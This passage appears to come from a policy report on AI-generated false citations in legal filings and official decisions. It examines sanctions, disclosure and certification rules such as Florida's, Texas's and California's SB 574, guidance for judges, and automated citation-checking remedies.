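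Fee awards are more unusual in the United States, where each side normally pays its own lawyers, than in England, where the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs. The distinctive penalty in England is therefore making the lawyer pay those costs instead of the client.

Contempt can carry up to two years in prison, but carelessness is not enough to establish it. That leaves most cases to the regulators, who can examine a lawyer's wider practice and suspend or strike off the worst offenders. They may take much longer than a judge who already has the brief. American judges can fine a lawyer and then refer them for discipline, as several of those above did, but the size of the fine depends heavily on which judge hears the case.

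### Why officials rarely pay

When a government decision contains an invented source, the person or company affected can often get it cancelled, as KMG Wires did, but the official responsible seldom pays anything. When a lawyer's brief contains one, the lawyer may have to pay a large sum, and the client may still lose the case. One reason for the difference is that a judge has direct authority over a lawyer who signs a brief, whereas an administrative decision legally belongs to the public body rather than the official.

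The state is also better able to compensate people. Brigandi had not paid a $15,500 fine six months after the order, and no individual could have refunded Robodebt's victims. Officials who feared personal bills might conceal errors or refuse to decide difficult cases. Still, taxpayers pay under the present arrangement, and those who made the mistakes can leave before anyone reaches a finding. The child protection worker in Victoria resigned during the department's inquiries, and the chief constable of West Midlands Police retired with a payment of £57,800. Renfer, a lawyer answering to a judge, is one of the few exceptions, having lost his job.

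### Whether sanctions deter

Several judges think small fines have failed. Cushing wrote that earlier orders "have not stemmed the tide", and Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, so the daily rate more than doubled while penalties were rising.

The penalties may still have had an effect, because AI use was growing quickly and the number of cases might have risen even faster without them. The large sanctions were also too recent to have prevented most of the errors in those rulings. In *Jordan*, *Couvrette*, *Flycatcher* and *Fletcher*, the main sanctions order came between five and eleven months after the first faulty filing. If the penalties of December 2025 to March 2026 made lawyers more careful, the number of rulings should have begun to fall in the second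 half of 2026. It did, but Charlotin attributes the fall to better models, which would produce the same pattern.

A rough calculation shows what a fine can be expected to do. Let *q* be the chance that an unchecked brief contains a false citation, *d* the chance that somebody notices, *S* the cost to the lawyer if they do, and *C* the cost of checking. For a lawyer who cares only about money, checking is worthwhile when

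q × d × S > C

Suppose *q* is 50%, *d* is 10% and *S* is $5,000. The expected penalty is then $250. Looking up 20 citations at a minute each costs $100 for a lawyer who values her time at $300 an hour, so even a modest fine should persuade her to do it. Reading the relevant part of all 20 opinions, at 20 minutes each, costs $2,000. The penalty would have to reach $40,000 to justify that expense.

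These numbers are invented, but they suggest that lawyers who skipped the lookup were not weighing the risk carefully, or thought it was close to zero. Larger fines may do little to change that, though they could matter more for misrepresented holdings, which take longer to check. Doubling the chance of detection would change the calculation as much as doubling the fine, without requiring judges to impose ruinous fines.

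Better data could help show whether any fall in cases came from sanctions or from better models. Researchers should first sort the cases by filing date, then compare lawyers with self-represented litigants, who have less to fear from sanctions. Suppose cases involving lawyers fell by 60% and the others by 40%. If better models alone would have cut both by 40%, every 100 cases involving lawyers would have fallen to 60. They fell to 40, so something else cut the remaining 60 by a third. Sanctions could be the reason, but lawyers may also buy better tools, and the comparison would have to allow for that.

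Another test would be to compare random samples of briefs from Oregon, whose state courts have had a published scale of fines since December 2025, with samples from states that have none, before and after that date. Better models reached all these states at about the same time, so they would not explain a larger drop in false citations in Oregon. The most direct evidence would come from law firms that keep both the AI draft and the version they file. Fewer false citations in the drafts would show that the models have improved, while cleaner filings from drafts as bad as before would show that the lawyers have started checking.

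## Rules adopted since, tested against the cases

Sanctions punish false citations after someone has found them. Courts, legislatures and public bodies have also written rules meant to make people check before they file a document or make a decision. Most of these rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect, but we can ask whether they would have changed what people did in the earlier cases.

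### Disclosing the use of AI

Since December 2025, every filing before Judge Nina Wang in Colorado's federal court has needed a certificate about generative AI. *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) requires everyone who helped draft the filing to sign the certificate. If they used AI, they must certify that a person reviewed the AI's text for accuracy and that all citations refer to real authorities. Wang can strike a filing that lacks the certificate, though the party may file it again.

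Other courts have looser or stricter rules. Under a Northern District of Texas rule quoted in Yeary (2026), a party that used generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page. The judge can then order the party to identify which parts it prepared with AI. In the Western District of North Carolina, lawyers must certify that they did not use AI to prepare the brief, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The order exempts AI built into standard research services such as Westlaw, although those services make errors too.

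The usual objection is that disclosing AI use does not verify what a filing says. A lawyer can truthfully disclose that ChatGPT helped write a brief and still cite ten invented cases in it. Renfer, who hid his use of AI until a judge took him through the false quotations, would presumably have hidden it on a form too. Others could not have disclosed AI use they did not know about. The Florida lawyer who filed a paralegal's draft said he had no idea it contained AI-generated text, and the prosecutor in *LYC* may have copied an AI summary from search results.

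*Lacey* is the case that best supports requiring disclosure. Under an order like Wang's, the Ellis George lawyer who wrote the outline would have had to sign a statement about AI, so the K&L Gates lawyers would have learned where the outline came from before they filed the brief. They would then have had a reason to check all 27 citations. A certificate signed by only one person would lose most of this benefit, which comes from making colleagues tell each other about their use of AI.

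Disclosure also becomes less informative as more people use AI. If most briefs carry the notice, a judge can't use it to decide which ones to check. Law360 reports that Fuentes, a federal judge in Chicago, has withdrawn his disclosure order, which he considered no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. Such orders seem to be lawful. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a plaintiff who challenged an order with the same wording as Wang's, arguing among other things that it compelled speech and violated due process. The court found the arguments "without merit".

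### Certifying that the authorities exist

By the spring of 2026, several local courts in Florida had adopted their own orders on disclosing AI and certifying accuracy. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* order (2026) replaced them with one addition to the state's rule on signatures. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The court also barred local courts from setting their own disclosure or certification requirements.

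The new clause does not mention AI, so a judge can apply it without finding out how a false citation arose. That would have helped in *Ayinde* and *State v. Smith*, where nobody established the source. The clause is also stricter than the rest of the Florida rule, under which signers promise that a filing has good grounds only to the best of their knowledge and belief. The clause on authorities has no such limit, so a lawyer who searched carefully and still cited a non-existent case would have broken it, although the judge could decide not to impose a penalty.

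"Accurately cited" is less clear. It plainly covers a wrong name or page, but a lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover a correct citation to a case that decided something else. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) is more explicit. It would require signers to represent that they had verified the filing's accuracy, including that "the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". In appeals, this would extend to references to the trial record. Stephen Aarons's brief in New Mexico, which included invented testimony, would have broken the proposed Texas rule but arguably not the Florida one, which concerns only legal authorities.

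An official comment on the Texas proposal excludes disputes about how to interpret a real case. This is sensible because lawyers often disagree about what precedents mean, but it gives a defence to someone like Rollo, who insisted that his authorities supported his arguments. A judge would have to decide whether his account of *Perconti* was a bad reading or a fabrication. The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, but its *Rules Advisories* page still listed only the preliminary approval on 4 September, and Demir, who cites a court ruling from October, still describes the rule as a proposal.

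The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would change rules that apply to a lawyer's licence rather than to a particular filing. Under a new comment to the rule on candour, lawyers would have to make sure that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", which covers more than either the Florida or the Texas wording. Under another proposed comment, managers would have to make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI, which Butler Snow and Richards Layton already had. A second round of public comments closed on 6 August 2026.

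Some certification rules still apply only when a filer has used AI. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that the state's judges now require filers to verify all citations and evidence that AI tools produce, and threaten to end the cases of those who don't. The Eastern District of Texas has a similar rule for all litigants, according to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. Under such rules, a lawyer who denies using AI can dispute whether the duty applied.

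The newest of these rules comes from the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. From the start of 2027, lawyers and self-represented litigants there will have to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. If a party violates the rule, the judges may treat the affected issue as waived, so that the party loses that argument but keeps the rest, or they may dismiss the whole appeal.

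Another certificate probably would not have stopped the lawyers in the earlier cases, since they all already had a duty to check their work. LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief under penalty of perjury, Reeves ignored his own firm's rule on verification, and Rollo led his firm's training on AI.

A certificate might do more for people who don't know that AI invents cases. UNC Law Library calculated in June 2026 that about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's register involved self-represented litigants. For some of them, a sentence about whether the cited authorities exist could be the first warning they get, but only if they see it. Under the Florida rule, signing a filing counts as certifying it even if the filing doesn't contain the words, so a litigant who has never read the rule certifies without knowing it. Wang's certificate works better as a warning because somebody has to write it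 out.

### Whether the existing duties were enough

The Fifth Circuit proposed a special rule early on that would have required litigants to certify that they had reviewed and verified any AI-generated content (Strench, *The Fifth Circuit Takes on Generative AI*). After a public consultation, the court decided in 2024 not to adopt it, and several law scholars told Law360 that they agreed. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published that July, also relies on existing duties such as competence, candour and supervision. It advises lawyers that how much they need to check depends on the tool and the task.

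In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit took the same view in *Farris*. Calvert reports that the court said these duties "apply no matter the tools attorneys use" and listed six steps for lawyers who use AI. The legal research company Midpage supports California's rulemaking but notes in *Comments on California's proposed AI rule* that judges were punishing lawyers for citing fake, overruled and mischaracterised cases long before ChatGPT.

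Judges can punish AI errors without rules specific to AI. Judge Castel didn't need one to sanction Schwartz and LoDuca, and the Fifth Circuit fined Hersh without the rule it had rejected. The Tenth Circuit didn't need its new rule to punish a self-represented litigant severely. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), it rejected her appeal in an employment case and gave her misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissing it.

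However, the power to punish people for breaking a rule doesn't ensure that they understand beforehand what it requires. A trained lawyer knows that "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" means reading the case, but a tenant fighting an eviction would learn very little from that phrase. For lawyers, the main benefit of Florida's approach may be having one rule to follow instead of a different one in each local court, which was also the court's stated reason for adopting it.

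### California's law on personal verification

California went further on 30 September 2026, when the governor signed a bill on lawyers' use of AI. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) explains this as a ban on "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs. Lawyers must also disclose any use of AI in documents they submit to a court, and a filing may not contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified". California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, which would be 2027 for this one.

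The legislature weakened the bill's wording before passing it. In July, the bill required the lawyer to have "personally read and verified" each citation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). The final version leaves out "read". Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) calls the late amendment slight, but a lawyer could now argue that looking up the case is enough. A lookup would have found all three decisions discussed in *Fivehouse*. A separate clause, which requires reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of AI output, might still catch the invented quotations.

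The word "personally" would have barred Al-Haroun's solicitor from relying on his client's research and made a paralegal's review insufficient in *Leiske*. It would have made less difference in *Johnson v. Dunn*, because the law requires only one responsible lawyer to verify a citation. Cranford and Lunsford could still have assumed that Reeves had done it.

The new ban on unverified citations is part of an older section on signatures, which has two large gaps. Lawyers can avoid a penalty under that section if they withdraw or correct the document within 21 days of receiving the other side's motion or the judge's order to explain it. This rewards early honesty, which might have prevented most of the damage in *Mata*, but a lawyer who plans to withdraw if challenged has little to lose by filing an unchecked brief. The section also excludes motions about the disclosure of evidence, which was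 the subject of the brief in *Lacey*. That case was in federal court, but the ban would not cover a similar brief in a California state court, though the lawyer's general duty to verify AI output would still apply.

The duties to disclose AI and to verify citations personally do not apply to people who represent themselves. That spares them a burden, but they are the largest group in the registers. The courts will bear part of the cost of enforcing the law against lawyers. In *SB 574* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations warned of extra motions, disputes over evidence and sanctions proceedings, but could not estimate their cost.

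### Rules for judges and their staff

In late 2025, California's court system became one of the first in the United States to adopt rules on its own use of generative AI, according to Daily Journal's *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass Senate, head to Assembly*. Demir notes that courts must adopt policies that address hallucinated output. A separate standard advises judges to take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including material others prepared for them, and to consider whether to disclose it.

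An earlier version of SB 574 would have made judges disclose whether they or their staff had relied on AI for a ruling. Legislators replaced that requirement with an instruction to the state's Judicial Council to revisit the existing standard. California will therefore require lawyers to tell the judge when they use AI, without requiring judges to disclose their own use. The difference matters more now that the Los Angeles court is testing an AI clerk that reads filings for judges. At least nine other states have their own pilots, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

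The US federal courts issued interim guidance to their staff on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Judge Wingate's faulty order in Mississippi. It advises them to verify AI output independently and not to delegate decisions to AI, and leaves each court to write its own policy. Guidance for judges in England and Wales holds them personally responsible for anything issued in their name and warns against using AI to research law that they cannot verify independently. It does not generally require them to disclose their use of AI.

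More guidance would probably not have prevented Wingate's order or Judge Neals's in New Jersey, because by the judges' own accounts both drafts went out before the usual review. A filing system that blocked publication of an order until a second person had recorded a citation check would have addressed that failure. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia judge apparently signed a draft written by the winning side's lawyer, so a rule about the judge's own use of AI might not have applied. California's standard might cover such a draft if "on their behalf" includes orders that a party's lawyer writes.

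### Instructions to the professions in India and England

The Supreme Court of India set aside tribunal rulings that relied on fake precedents and directed the Bar Council, which regulates advocates, to establish guidelines. This account comes from OECD's *Indian Supreme Court Overturns Rulings Based on Fake AI-Generated Legal Precedents*, a machine-written summary in an incident monitor, so the exact terms of the direction are uncertain. Guidelines for advocates would not have applied to the trial judge in Andhra Pradesh or the tax officer in the KMG Wires case.

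In England, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, consulted in early 2026 on the use of AI to prepare court documents. It proposed no general duty to disclose AI use in legal arguments for which a named lawyer takes responsibility, but for trial witness statements it proposed a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate or rephrase the evidence. The distinction makes sense, because a reader can look up a legal citation but cannot independently recover a witness's original words. Such a declaration would have forced the officer in the Gibson case to stop or lie, but the council deals only with civil cases, and Gibson's was criminal.

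### Government decisions and reports

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusually specific about human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2027, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*.

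The Dutch childcare benefits model is the kind of system that Article 14 covers. Its reviewers saw a high score but no reason for it, so they could not have interpreted the output as the law requires. But Article 14 would not have changed the all-or-nothing recovery rule, which caused most of the financial damage. A system like Robodebt would probably fall outside the AI Act, because the act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The experiment with personnel and banking professionals suggests that awareness of bias is a weak protection.

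The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. If the benefits office had listed nationality as an indicator in such a register, an outsider might have objected years before the office removed it. That would have required the office to describe its model honestly and someone outside to read the entry.

After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that Australian departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026, when government agencies and many companies will have to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. A statement that a department uses software to compare tax and benefit records would not have revealed Robodebt's income averaging, but the published formula would have. Publishing the software's rules would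 also have helped with the Targeted Compliance Framework, because outsiders could have compared them with the amended law.

A government can set requirements for consultants' reports in the contract. If Deloitte's Australian contract had required the firm to disclose its use of AI when it delivered the report, officials would have had a reason to check the reference list before publishing. A stronger term would require the consultant to supply the relevant page of every source. That would probably raise the fee, but it would make it much harder to write a claim first and find a reference for it afterwards.

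South Africa's remedy, a panel of experts, should improve the substance of its AI policy, but checking the references would have been a smaller job. The Next Web reports that the false references named real journals, and that editors at three of them confirmed to News24 that they had never published the cited articles. At five minutes each, an official could have looked up all 67 references in less than six hours. Reading the sources would have taken longer, but still much less time than the redraft.

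West Midlands Police suspended Copilot and apologised after the false report on the Maccabi fans, according to another machine-written summary, OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*. Without Copilot, the officers would probably not have cited a match that never took place. The suspension does not address errors that people introduced themselves, or the habit of keeping only evidence that supported a ban. Officers can still find AI summaries in an ordinary search engine. If the intelligence unit had been required to compare each claim with its source, it could have caught all of these errors, whatever tool the officers used.

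### Building the check into the filing

All the rules for courts described so far rely on somebody deciding to check. A court could instead make checking part of the filing process in several ways.

| Remedy | Earlier cases it could have exposed | What it would miss | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic lookup of every citation | *Mata*, *Ayinde*, *Johnson* | Invented quotations and holdings from real cases, as in *Fivehouse* | The court, and filers who have to answer false alarms |
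| Link to each authority in an independent database | The same cases, and *Fivehouse* if the opponent or judge follows the links | Anything nobody reads | The filer, especially one without a paid database |
| Copy of each authority with the relevant passage marked | Probably *Fivehouse* and *Leiske* as well | Passages taken out of context; invented facts about a trial | The filer, in time and database fees |
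| Free access to all case law | None by itself | Anything nobody checks | Taxpayers or donors |

Running the model is the cheap part of an automatic check. In Demir's test, 1,000 questions about what a case decided cost about 66 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash and roughly a cent with Perplexity's decision model. Each question already contained a passage from a judgment and a list of possible answers, whereas a checker for real briefs would first have to obtain the opinion, which may be available only in a commercial database.

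False alarms are a bigger burden. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs with 20 citations each, and its database lacks 5% of the genuine cases they cite. A simple lookup would wrongly flag about 1,000 citations. If a clerk needed five minutes to clear each one, the court would spend about 83 hours on them. If the warnings went to the filers instead, each would have about one to check. On these illustrative numbers, it is better to warn the filer before submission than to alert the judge afterwards. The system should also accept the document despite the warning, because a self-represented litigant who cites a real but obscure case could otherwise miss a deadline.

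Links are better evidence than copies from the filer, which can also be fake, as in *Mata*. A link to CourtListener or an official court website takes the reader to a text that the filer did not produce. Linking every citation in a 20-citation brief might take a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription 20 minutes. Someone without a subscription may spend an afternoon searching free collections and still be unable to link to a genuine decision that those collections lack.

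When Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his ruling, the legal publishers Westlaw and Lexis at first imported its full text and added links to other fake cases, as UNC Law Library recounts. Within days they replaced the text with an image. Both now put a warning on judgments that discuss invented authorities. They also try not to link the false citations, though they have sometimes linked one to a real case with the same number. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling about hallucinated cases. These measures protect researchers from fakes that a court has identified, but not from an invented case that a judge has unknowingly relied on.

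Liu and colleagues recommend automatic checking tools, public access to legal data, and guidance on AI for people without lawyers. Free access would make every other remedy easier to carry out. In Canada, a self-represented litigant can use CanLII, which is free, to check that cited authorities exist, as a rule there requires. In the United States, the same person may lose an appeal for failing to verify a case that only subscribers can read. Until that changes, courts could require self-represented litigants to verify only the authorities they can open free of charge, and ask them to mark any others as unchecked. The judge or the opposing lawyer would then know which ones they had to look up.
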